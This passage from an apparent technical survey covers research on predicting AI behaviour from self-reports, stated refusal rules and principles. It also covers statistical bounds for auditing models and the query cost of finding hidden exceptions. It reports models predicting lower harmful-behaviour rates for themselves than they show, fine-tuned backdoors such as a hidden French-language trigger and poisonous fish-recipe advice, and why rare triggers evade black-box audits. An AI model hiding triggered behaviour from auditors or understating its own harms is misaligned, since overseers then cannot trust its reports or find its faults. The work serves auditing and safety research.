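The basic control is to run the same prompt without the explanation and count only the difference. A further control replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator cannot just classify the text itself. But an explanation can reveal which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a mock explanation that only named the class, with no information about how the classifier decides. It outperformed every real method they compared it with. They recommend that every such test include a mock explanation like this, more examples that the model gets wrong, and tasks that simulators cannot easily solve unaided.

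Hiding the names of the responses is less useful when the question is whether an assistant will refuse. A tester can instead give the reader a description of assistants in general, or of a different assistant. If the reader predicts just as well, the original description contained nothing useful about the particular model.

### Models that describe themselves

A model can describe itself when asked how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such answers with controls of this kind. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and other behaviours. They tested twelve entries from six developers, including three models that appeared twice, once with reasoning and once without.

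Each evaluation measured a rate under many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the predictions do not track the measured rates.

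| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last column uses the average of the other models' answers about themselves to predict the model under test. This average did at least as well as the model's own answers. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the correlation was 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. They conclude that a model's self-description mostly describes AI assistants in general.

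Records of past behaviour helped, but a model had no advantage in using records of its own behaviour. A model given its own measured rates under some conditions predicted its rates under the rest with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a different model, reached 0.28 from the same records.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. The share was about 4% for capability, since models largely find the same subjects hard, and up to about 97% for whether AI agents follow the policies set for them. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted capability with a correlation of 0.83, but did not predict results on one of the two agent evaluations, where the correlation was −0.09. Self-reports might have been most useful for the agent evaluations, but their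 correlations were only 0.01 and 0.08.

In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact test questions. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

The largest models were not detectably better at this. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher than for those of smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

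### Training models to describe themselves

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

Pres and colleagues had more success with rules about refusal. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state in two or three sentences what it would and would not write for a category of requests, such as those that invite discrimination. Separately, they sampled its responses to requests in that category. A jury, consisting of the same language model prompted to adopt different ethical outlooks, scored how well each response fitted the rule. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating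 rules that fitted its responses, with a penalty that kept the responses from changing much.

A rule can fit every response and still be too vague to predict any of them. In early attempts, the model often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in all situations. Pres and colleagues avoided this with stricter questions and additional rewards. They also warn that the training requests must include some that the model refuses, or a vague rule will score as well as a precise one.

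To test the rules, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 400 requests near the border between harmful and harmless. Gemini then predicted whether Llama would refuse each request, with and without Llama's stated rule. Before training, Llama's rules had a gain of −0.09, so they made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After training, the gain was 0.81. If Gemini had been right on 60% of requests without a rule, a gain of 0.81 would bring it to 92%.

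In another test, Gemini used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse or accept. Before training, Llama refused only 36% of the requests that its rule implied it would refuse. After training, it refused 92% of them and still accepted 99% of those that its rule implied it would accept.

The team also trained Llama's responses to fit its rules. The share of attacks that succeeded in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules did not become more informative, as the gain from reading one fell to −0.29. Training both rules and responses gave a gain of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

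The gain of 0.81 is strong evidence that models can learn to give useful descriptions of when they refuse. But it is a gain over having no rule, and comparing Llama's rule with another model's would be a stricter test. Pres and colleagues did not test adversarial requests, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour, because training rewards a rule only for the responses that happen to come up.

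In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) target rare behaviour. They studied seven versions of the language model Qwen3-14B with behaviours planted by fine-tuning, and an eighth with none. One version answered in French whenever a rare string preceded the request. Another had learned to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and also gave other dangerous advice when a request mentioned the sea. For each version, they used the fine-tuning data and the model's activations to train an adapter that makes the model describe what it learned in fine-tuning.

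They asked each version 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers named the behaviour they were looking for. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method that trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviours and applies it to new ones. With the new method, 29% of answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 59% with the earlier one.

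An answer can count as a hit without letting a reader predict the model's responses. For the version with the French trigger, an answer counted if it said that the model switches to French, even if it didn't mention the trigger. Someone who believed such an answer would expect French replies to ordinary requests and would nearly always be wrong. The answer is still useful to an auditor, who can start looking for whatever makes the model switch to French.

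The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just the contents of its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages of the French-speaking model's fine-tuning. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model responded weakly or not at all to the trigger, and rose above 0.5 once the model responded reliably.

### Compressing preferences into principles

A description can also come from records of past choices. In *constitutional AI*, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, and developers train a model on those judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards. They start with pairs of responses and a record of which one an annotator preferred, and look for principles that let a language model reconstruct those choices. In symbols, they look for the list c that maximises

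agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when it follows c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of choices that are the same, so 100% minus the agreement is the mismatch rate on this set of comparisons. The method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
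2. An algorithm groups suggestions with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one suggestion at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the method counts how often the principle gives the right choice, gives the wrong one or does not apply.
5. The method discards principles that do not help or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by right choices minus wrong ones and keeps the top n.

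Steps 4 and 5 matter most. Performance fell on every dataset where the researchers left them out, and without them the principles were no better than chance on preferences that ran against the model's own.

Findeis and colleagues call this compression, but the principles can take more bits than the choices they summarize. In one of their artificial datasets, 30 choices followed three principles, including "prefer cats over dogs". That principle alone takes 168 bits at eight bits per character, while the 30 choices take only one bit each for a reader who has the texts. The principles are useful despite their length only if they predict further choices, so they need to be tested on pairs that weren't used to derive them.

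The researchers ran this test on human preferences from AlpacaEval, a collection used to compare language models, with 65 pairs for deriving principles and 65 for testing them. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices when asked only for the better response, and the principles brought no real improvement. When the researchers reversed all the choices, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles. With 324 pairs for each purpose, the figures were 34% and 61%.

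A gain of 39 percentage points shows that a few sentences can convey preferences that a model does not share, but not that these were the best sentences. An annotator that reversed GPT-4o's usual judgement would have agreed with about 73% of the reversed choices, and it could be told to do this in one short instruction.

A principle can also match choices without being the reason for them. In 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the responses of two models, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched the user's vote in 57% of the cases to which it applied, but few voters can have wanted excessive length. Findeis and colleagues stress that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

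### What people can predict

People can predict some complicated systems, provided the behaviour matches an idea they already have. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Each participant looked at a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, then practised predicting which of two posts it would rank higher, with feedback on each attempt. They were then tested on new pairs without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

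The researchers proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. The number of likes does, but the proportion of commas in the punctuation does not.
- **Compact:** the ranking follows a single idea. One algorithm that fails this condition favours good writing in posts with few likes and bad writing in posts with many, or the reverse.
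- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. People may disagree with an algorithm about which posts are caring, for example.

Participants' predictions were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other twenty. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the twenty. The five included rankings by toxicity and by writing quality, both computed by large neural networks. Describing such a network in full takes billions of bits, but a reader whose judgement of good writing matches the network's rankings can predict them from the words "writing quality" alone.

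Part of the difference follows from how the researchers built the algorithms. They made several of the unaligned ones by adding random noise, which nobody can predict, to a simpler ranking. The experiment also came close to measuring whether people and the algorithm apply an idea in the same way. The comma algorithm is better evidence, because it is simple and exact and most participants still could not predict it.

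The participants had no written description, so the study tested whether they could work out the rule from examples. A sentence about commas might have let many of them predict the comma algorithm. Written descriptions may therefore help most when the rule is simple but people are unlikely to think of it.

About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though their description of the algorithm matched it poorly or not at all. For example, someone who believes that an algorithm counts retweets can predict well when it actually counts likes, because posts with many likes also tend to have many retweets. Their predictions would get worse on posts with many of one but few of the other.

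### Describing a model with two numbers

Descriptions can consist of numbers instead of words. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the published scores of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They hid some of these scores and tried to predict them from the rest.

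Their method gives each model m two numbers, u and v, and each benchmark b two numbers, p and q, such that roughly

log(s / (1 − s)) ≈ u_m p_b + v_m q_b

where s is the model's score as a fraction. The logarithm stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where scores have little room to move. The method alternates between adjusting the models' numbers and adjusting the benchmarks' until the formula fits the known scores well, and then uses it to fill in the missing ones. For a reader who already has the benchmarks' numbers, a model's whole set of scores takes two numbers, or 32 bits at 16 bits each.

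The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points out of 100. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores for 27 new models, using data from before each model's release and five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points. These predictions are fairly accurate given how noisy the published scores are. Randomness in a model's answers alone can change a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and different testing software can change it by more than 5.

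The two-number description put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark, counting a difference of up to five points in the true scores as a tie. The natural baseline, guessing each benchmark's average score, cannot rank models because it gives them all the same score.

Averages are easier to predict than single responses because errors on individual questions partly cancel out. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently of the others. Its score will typically land within about 1.3 points of 80%. But even a score of exactly 80% doesn't show which 200 questions the model got wrong. There are about 2^717 possible sets, so identifying them could take about 717 more bits. If two models both score 80% but never miss the same question, then one is right and the other wrong on 40% of the benchmark.

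Some questions are harder than others, and a reader who can identify them will predict individual answers better than one who has only the score, which doesn't identify them. For the same reason, a user given an accurate prediction that a model refuses 1% of harmless requests would not know whether it will refuse the next one.

### Cases that a document leaves open

Developers often train several models to follow the same published document. If someone uses that document to predict all of them, differences between the models limit its accuracy. Suppose two models each always give the same response to the same request, and they differ on a share d of requests. On each of those requests, a shared prediction is wrong for at least one of the models. Their mismatch rates m₁ and m₂ therefore satisfy

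m₁ + m₂ ≥ d

If two models disagree on 10% of requests, the document has a mismatch rate of at least 5% for one of them.

When Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models against its Model Spec, the compliance rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking differed by 17 percentage points, so one model complied and the other did not on at least 17% of the test conversations. The share could be higher, because the model with the higher rate may have failed on some conversations where the other complied. The two may also have responded differently where both complied, which compliance rates do not measure.

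This kind of divergence may occur because training failed to make the model follow a clear instruction, or because the document allows more than one response. Asking several readers what the document requires can help distinguish the two. If they agree and the model does something else, training is the more likely cause, but if they disagree, the document is unclear on that case.

Pres and colleagues used a similar idea when they gave their jurors conflicting ethical outlooks. They expected the jurors to disagree about a vague rule, such as a promise to be a good and respectful model, and to reach similar verdicts under a precise one. Findeis and colleagues found that the choice of reader can matter a great deal. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo the same principles for the reversed AlpacaEval choices. GPT-4o reached 66% agreement, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance. The main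 cause was probably that GPT-3.5-Turbo is bad at following principles that conflict with its usual choices, since models from Anthropic's Claude family followed one such list better. All these models received the principles in a prompt, and models trained on a document could diverge by a different amount.

Suppose a document settles 99% of the requests to the small model and clearly identifies the 1% it leaves open, which the model decides without any pattern. Describing those decisions takes one bit for each of the 10,486 open requests, far less than the 85,000 bits needed for the same number of scattered exceptions, because the document already shows where the open cases are. Two models that each decided the open cases by coin toss would disagree on about half of them, or 0.5% of all requests. Adding "When in doubt, refuse" to the document would take 168 bits and settle every open case,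 as long as both models followed it.

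## What a random sample proves about a description

An auditor can test whether a model follows a written rule by drawing requests at random from the test distribution, sending them to the model, and comparing each response with the rule's prediction. If every response matches, how much that proves depends on whether someone wrote the rule before or after seeing the responses.

### A description fixed before the sample

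Suppose the rule's true mismatch rate is ε. Each i.i.d. request then has a chance of 1 − ε of producing the predicted response, so the chance that all n requests do so is

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

The right-hand side equals δ when ε is ln(1/δ)/n. A rule with a higher mismatch rate than that has a chance of less than δ of getting through n queries without a mismatch. An auditor who sees no mismatch can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

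mismatch rate ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 matching responses. The formula does not include the description's length, so a 100,000-bit document gets the same bound as the 200-bit rule.

The remaining 5% is the chance that a rule with too high a mismatch rate passes the test, not the chance that a rule that has passed has too high a rate. If an auditor tested 1,000 rules with mismatch rates just above 0.03%, each on its own sample, about 50 would show no mismatch, and the bound would be wrong for all 50.

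### A description fitted to the responses

An auditor who looks for a rule after seeing the responses may find one that fits by luck. Suppose a model decides every request by coin toss, and an auditor checks 20 of its responses against a list of 1,048,576 random rules. Each rule has a one in 1,048,576 chance of matching all 20 responses, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. That rule will be wrong on about half of new requests. If the auditor treated that rule as chosen in advance, the formula above would give a mismatch rate of at most 15%.

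The correction uses the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. There are 2^k descriptions of k bits. Each one with a mismatch rate above ε has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of matching the whole sample, so the chance that any of them does is at most 2^k e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

mismatch rate ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

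This is the *Occam bound*, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. It holds for all k-bit descriptions at once, including whichever one the auditor picks. For the 200-bit rule and 10,000 matching responses, it is about 1.4%, 47 times the 0.03% bound for a rule fixed beforehand. If the small model's requests are all equally likely, the Occam bound allows about 14,850 exceptions, and the bound for a fixed rule allows about 314.

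Long fitted descriptions need very large samples. With 10,000 responses, the bound reaches 100%, and is therefore worthless, when the description is about 14,400 bits (1,800 characters) long. A fitted description of 100,000 bits needs about 6.9 million matching responses for a bound of 1%.

The auditor can avoid this penalty by collecting fresh responses after the description is finished. If about 300 of them all match the description, the bound is 1%, however long the description is. Findeis and colleagues did something similar when they kept half of their preference pairs for testing. The Occam bound is useful mainly when fresh responses are unavailable, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model.

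A sample is fresh only until someone uses it to change the description. An author who rewrites a description after each failed test, and then tests it on the same responses, is fitting it to those responses. Comparing several candidates on one sample weakens the bound much less if the auditor lists them all beforehand. A list of 1,000 candidates adds about 10 bits, which raises the bound for 10,000 matching responses from 0.03% to 0.1%.

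### Which bits count

The length k must come from a code that the auditor chose before drawing the sample. If the descriptions differ in length, the code must also be *prefix-free*, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−k) over all descriptions is then at most 1, so the auditor can assign each description a share 2^(−k) of the permitted error δ, and the formula stays the same.

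The length of a description does not include knowledge that the reader had before the sample was drawn. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) applies this idea to machine-learning models developed after a test set became public. It counts the bits needed to describe a model to an imaginary referee who knows everything that humanity knew when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. In an audit, English and general knowledge of AI assistants would therefore add no bits. If the auditors coined a phrase such as "the usual loophole" while reading the sampled responses, they would have to count the length of its full explanation.

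A better code can considerably reduce the number of bits in a description written in words. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) bounds the error of image classifiers controlled by text prompts, including prompts chosen after seeing the labelled images. If a language model gives a prompt probability p, the prompt takes −log₂ p bits, so likely sentences take fewer bits. With a good language model, ordinary English takes very roughly one bit per character instead of eight. The 100,000-bit document would then take about 12,500 bits, and a bound of 1% would require about 870,000 matching responses. The guarantee would fail if the language model had trained on the sampled responses, because the code would then depend on the sample.

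*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that without such a code, even a short prompt can be too long for a small sample to give a useful bound. If all sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are treated as equally likely, each one takes about 780 bits. Even if all 500 responses in a sample matched, the upper bound on the error rate would exceed 100%.

### Samples that contain mismatches

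Most descriptions of real models will get some responses wrong. If m̂ is the mismatch rate in the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

mismatch rate ≤ m̂ + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For a description fixed beforehand, k is 0, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 responses. The same margin takes about 347 million responses for a fitted document of 100,000 bits. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many responses.

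Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when mismatches are rare, because it allows for the much larger random variation that occurs at rates near 50%. The Chernoff bound takes the observed rate into account. It is the largest mismatch rate m that satisfies

m̂ ln(m̂/m) + (1 − m̂) ln((1 − m̂)/(1 − m)) ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

The table gives the resulting bounds for 10,000 responses at 95% confidence.

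| Mismatches in the sample | Rule fixed beforehand | 200-bit rule fitted to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 100, using Hoeffding | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 100, using Chernoff | 1.3% | 3.7% |

### What an average leaves out

All these bounds limit the average mismatch rate over the test distribution. If a service receives ten million requests a day from that distribution, a mismatch rate of 0.03% means the rule gets about 3,000 responses a day wrong. The bound does not identify any of these responses, and searching for even one requires separate work. The sample also cannot show whether the true rate is far below 0.03% unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

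The exceptions may also be concentrated in one topic. If one request in 1,000 concerns weapons, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten such requests. If all ten responses match the description, the auditor can conclude only that the mismatch rate on weapon requests is at most 30%. An auditor who cares about that topic can sample it separately, and 300 matching responses would lower the limit to 1%.

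A mismatch rate counts a refused cake recipe the same as working malware. The auditor can weight mismatches by severity, but Hoeffding's margin then grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Suppose an ordinary mismatch counts as 1 and a mismatch on a weapon request counts as 100. With 10,000 responses and a rule fixed beforehand, the margin becomes 1.22 per request. If the rule were wrong on every request but none concerned weapons, the average error would be 1, which is less than the margin.

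A rule that correctly predicts the response to one request may fail on a slightly different one. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem for classifiers that a user can only query. One query is enough to check whether the classifier gets a labelled example right, but checking whether a small change to the example would alter the output may take many more, and for some simple classes of classifier the number needed has no upper limit. So 10,000 matching responses do not show that the rule would still hold if an attacker reworded each of those requests in the most damaging way.

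### Compression bounds for language models

Researchers have applied the Occam bound to language models to explain why they predict new text well despite having billions of parameters. Here the k bits encode a compressed version of the network, and the bound limits the network's average loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each token of text. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of V tokens gives a loss of log₂ V bits per token, and researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no lower than this.

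Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first bounds for large language models that beat random guessing. They had to solve three problems:

- Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so they treated whole documents as the independent draws.
- The loss has no upper limit, because a network can give almost zero probability to the token that comes next. They mixed the network's predictions with a small share α of random guessing, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α).
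- There are far fewer documents than parameters, so the network must compress extremely well. They trained only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to all the adjusted weights.

For a network with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compression badly damaged the network. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for a normally trained one, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The normally trained network had a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits. Comparing this with its held-out loss shows that a fresh sample can give much more information about accuracy than a bound based on length.

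### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set has far more tokens than documents, so a bound based on the number of tokens can allow a much longer code. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues derived such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent. They compare the loss on each token with the loss expected given the preceding text. The difference has mean zero whatever that text is, so a martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality applies.

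The resulting bounds cover models that write fluent text. LLaMA2-7B, with its weights rounded to 2 bits each, had a bound of 4.28 bits per token on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bound for LLaMA2-70B was worse, at 6.39, because its compressed file is much larger.

Counting tokens changes what the bound covers. The bound then limits the expected loss on new next tokens drawn after the contexts in the data, and does not extend to new contexts. The equivalent in an audit would be a guarantee about sending the same requests again. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this expected loss is still informative because many tokens could plausibly follow most contexts. In their tests, an estimate of it also closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes performed on other tasks.

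Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-based bound by measuring how much the loss varies. The main term is now proportional to the number of code bits per training token, rather than to the square root of that number. Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000, weights of 3 bits each, and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. The bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

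Rounded weights still take more bits as a network grows, even if training has put little information into each one. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process instead:

1. A student network generates numbered candidate batches of text from a random seed that the decoder also has.
2. A teacher network, usually one trained on real text, selects a batch in such a way that the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution.
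3. The code records only the number of the selected batch.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

The decoder can regenerate each batch from its number and repeat the student's training without the teacher. When student and teacher already agree, the selection takes very few bits. The full code came to about 1 bit per parameter for networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Encoding networks this way can be prohibitively slow, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the code length without encoding any.

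On text split into single characters, the bound for a student with 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats per character above the student's training loss. This gap shrank as the networks grew. It can't be compared directly with the 1.8 nats per token in the earlier example, since a token usually contains several characters. The bound applies to the student, not to the teacher it imitates.

None of these results limits the mismatch rate of a description of a model. In them, the network serves as the description, and human text is what it predicts. A network can have an excellent bound on text even if the rule "Refuse malware or weapons" mispredicts most of its responses. The Occam bound could cover a compressed copy fitted to an audited model's responses, but a copy of 14 billion bits, the estimated storage capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters, would need about 970 billion matching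 responses to bound its mismatch rate at 1%.

### Whether compression implies generalisation

The Occam bound implies that a short description that fits a large sample will also predict new cases, provided the code was fixed in advance. Showing that such a short code exists is harder for ordinary trained networks. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does under certain conditions.

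They measure a network's complexity by its *prequential regret*. Like Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, it starts from the number of bits needed to send the training labels while the network learns from them. It then subtracts the bits the finished network would need for the same labels rather than for new ones, so it requires no test set.

Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on how likely training is to produce them when the inputs stay the same and the labels vary. The proof requires the finished network to give the training labels at least as much probability as would someone inferring them from the weights and inputs. This condition can fail if the network fits its training data badly, or memorizes them so thoroughly that the weights almost reveal the labels.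 Nobody can check it directly for a realistic network.

They then combine this result with a theorem by Avrim Blum and John Langford to bound the number of errors on a finite test set. The bound for deterministic training is too weak to give a useful number. It assumes the examples are split at random into training and test sets, and the description must also specify the split. A network that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example corresponds to exactly one possible split. The bound rules out only outcomes less likely than a single split, so it cannot rule out even this network.

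The experiments provide better support. The team trained 540 image classifiers, varying their depth and training settings, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an earlier measure of the information in the weights correlated at only 0.08. Results were similar for 99 classifiers trained on the related CIFAR-100, apart from three that had barely learned their training data and had negative regret.

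These correlations show that regret can help rank image classifiers by how well they generalise, but not that it guarantees how well any one classifier will generalise. Yang and colleagues did not test language models and left open whether the theorem extends from a finite test set to all future examples.

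## How many queries it takes to find an exception

If the small model follows the 200-bit rule on every request except one, a random sample of 10,000 requests would almost certainly miss the exception, and finding it usually takes far more queries.

### One hidden exception

A complete description of this model states the rule and the exception. Identifying one of 2^20 requests takes 20 bits, so the whole description takes about 220 bits. Anyone who has this description can confirm the exception with a single query.

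An auditor who knows the rule but has no information about the exception has to try requests one at a time. If the auditor never repeats a request, the exception is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search. Finding it takes about 524,000 queries on average, half the number of requests. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor has to try 95% of the requests, or about 996,000. After 10,000 queries, the chance is below 1%.

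Independent random draws are less efficient because some requests come up more than once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers exceptions that make up a share ε of the test distribution. Finding one takes 1/ε random queries on average, and keeping the chance of missing them all at or below η takes ln(1/η)/ε queries. For the small model, that is about 1.05 million queries on average and 3.14 million for a 95% chance of finding an exception.

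Choosing each query based on earlier responses doesn't help, because every response before the first exception is the one the rule predicts. Srivastava proves this for exceptions placed at random, where each request has probability ε of being an exception. The chance that m queries include an exception is at most mε, however the auditor chooses them.

If an exception is equally likely to be in any of 2^t places, specifying its location takes t bits, but finding it takes on the order of 2^t queries. Each extra bit doubles the search. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a request begins with four particular words, each from a list of 2,048. Specifying the four words takes 44 bits, less than six characters at eight bits each. Finding them would take 8.8 trillion queries on average, or about 280 years at 1,000 queries per second.

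Exceptions that cover many requests are much easier to find than their description length suggests. A pattern of seven particular answers, like the one described earlier, takes 24 bits to describe, but one request in 128 fits it, so a random search takes 128 queries on average. Most of those bits specify which seven questions matter, and an auditor can hit an exception without knowing that. About 2,450 random requests have a 95% chance of including a match for each of the ten million such patterns. Similarly, if the model has 10,486 scattered exceptions, an auditor will find the first after about 100 queries, although listing them all requires trying nearly every request.

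A clue can also shorten the search. Suppose the small model's single exception depends on all twenty answers, but the model responds noticeably more slowly whenever the first ten match the exception. The auditor can find those ten answers with at most 1,024 queries and the other ten with at most another 1,024.

### Many candidates and little information per query

In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) generalise the problem of the hidden exception. They study reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many policies can earn almost the same reward and still differ in rare situations, so the reward doesn't show which one the agent has learned.

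To measure how many different behaviours an auditor may face, they represent each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They then sort the policies that earn nearly the highest reward into groups. Every policy in a group must be within a total variation distance of 1/H from a common centre, where H is roughly the number of steps that count. The *capacity* is

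log₂ (smallest number of groups that covers all these policies)

This is the number of bits needed to identify the group an agent's policy belongs to. It covers only policies in the class under audit, such as those a particular training process could have produced.

Capacity measures how many candidates there are, but the cost of an audit also depends on how many of them each query can rule out. A set of M candidate policies has *b-sparse signatures* if every situation has a default response from which at most b candidates depart. If the agent is equally likely to have any of the M policies, then n queries identify the right one with probability at most

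(nb + 1) / M

Each query can expose at most b candidates, so n queries can expose at most nb. The agent's policy is among them with probability at most nb/M. Otherwise every response is the default, and the auditor can only guess among the remaining candidates, of which there are at least M − nb. This guess adds at most 1/M to the chance of success.

The model with one hidden exception fits this description. There are 1,048,576 candidates, one for each possible exception, and b is 1 because each query exposes only one candidate. The formula again gives about 996,000 queries for a 95% chance of success. Shihab and colleagues construct an example in which 1,024 policies all earn the maximum reward, and each takes an unusual action on its own branch of the environment. The capacity is 10 bits, and identifying the policy with 90% probability takes 921 queries. A complete list of the candidates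 would not help, because the auditor must still check each branch separately.

Shihab and colleagues stress that high capacity alone does not make an audit hard. Their counterexample is an agent that takes a shortest route from one corner of an eight-by-eight grid to the opposite corner. There are 3,432 such routes, so identifying one takes 11.7 bits, more than in the previous example. But the auditor can learn the whole route in 14 queries by asking which way the agent moves from the first square, then from the next square it reaches, and so on. The first response rules out half of the routes.

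The exact bound assumes that a query reveals the agent's full probabilities for each action. An auditor who sees only sampled actions needs more queries. Suppose there are M places where an anomaly might be. Responses follow a distribution p₀ everywhere except at the anomaly, where they follow p₁. Detecting whether there is an anomaly with reasonable reliability takes a number of samples of the order of

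M / β

where β is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between p₀ and p₁, the average amount of evidence that one sample at the right place provides. The auditor doesn't know the right place, so on average only one sample in M lands there. After n samples the auditor has collected about nβ/M of evidence, and this total has to reach a fixed level.

For example, suppose an agent takes some action 50% of the time at 1,023 places and 58% of the time at one other. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 160,000 samples. If the rate at the other place is only 52%, the figure rises to 2.56 million, because a shift a quarter as large requires 16 times as many samples.

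Shihab and colleagues also applied the formula to measurements from agents trained to navigate a simulated maze. With 160 possible locations for an anomaly, the formula gave a scale of 8,000 samples for a small shift in the agent's movements and 320 for a shift five times as large. They do not claim that all such environments are hard to audit.

A developer can make the audit easier by reducing the number of candidates. Shihab and colleagues suggest penalizing policies during training if they differ from a reference policy. On a six-by-six grid with 252 shortest routes, a mild penalty left 16 routes within the allowed margin of the best score, and a stronger one left only the reference route. The method requires a reference policy that the auditor already trusts.

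### Two families with the same response frequencies

Even the average amount of information per response doesn't determine how many queries an auditor needs. Hwang and Seok prove this in *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) with two families of image classifiers, FAST and SLOW. Every classifier has a backdoor, and the auditor has to find a small image patch that triggers it.

In one version, each family contains 24 models, and there are 24 candidate patches. Exactly one patch works on each model. The auditor knows how every model in the family responds to every patch, but not which model is under audit. A query applies one patch to a fixed image and returns a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means the patch triggered the backdoor.

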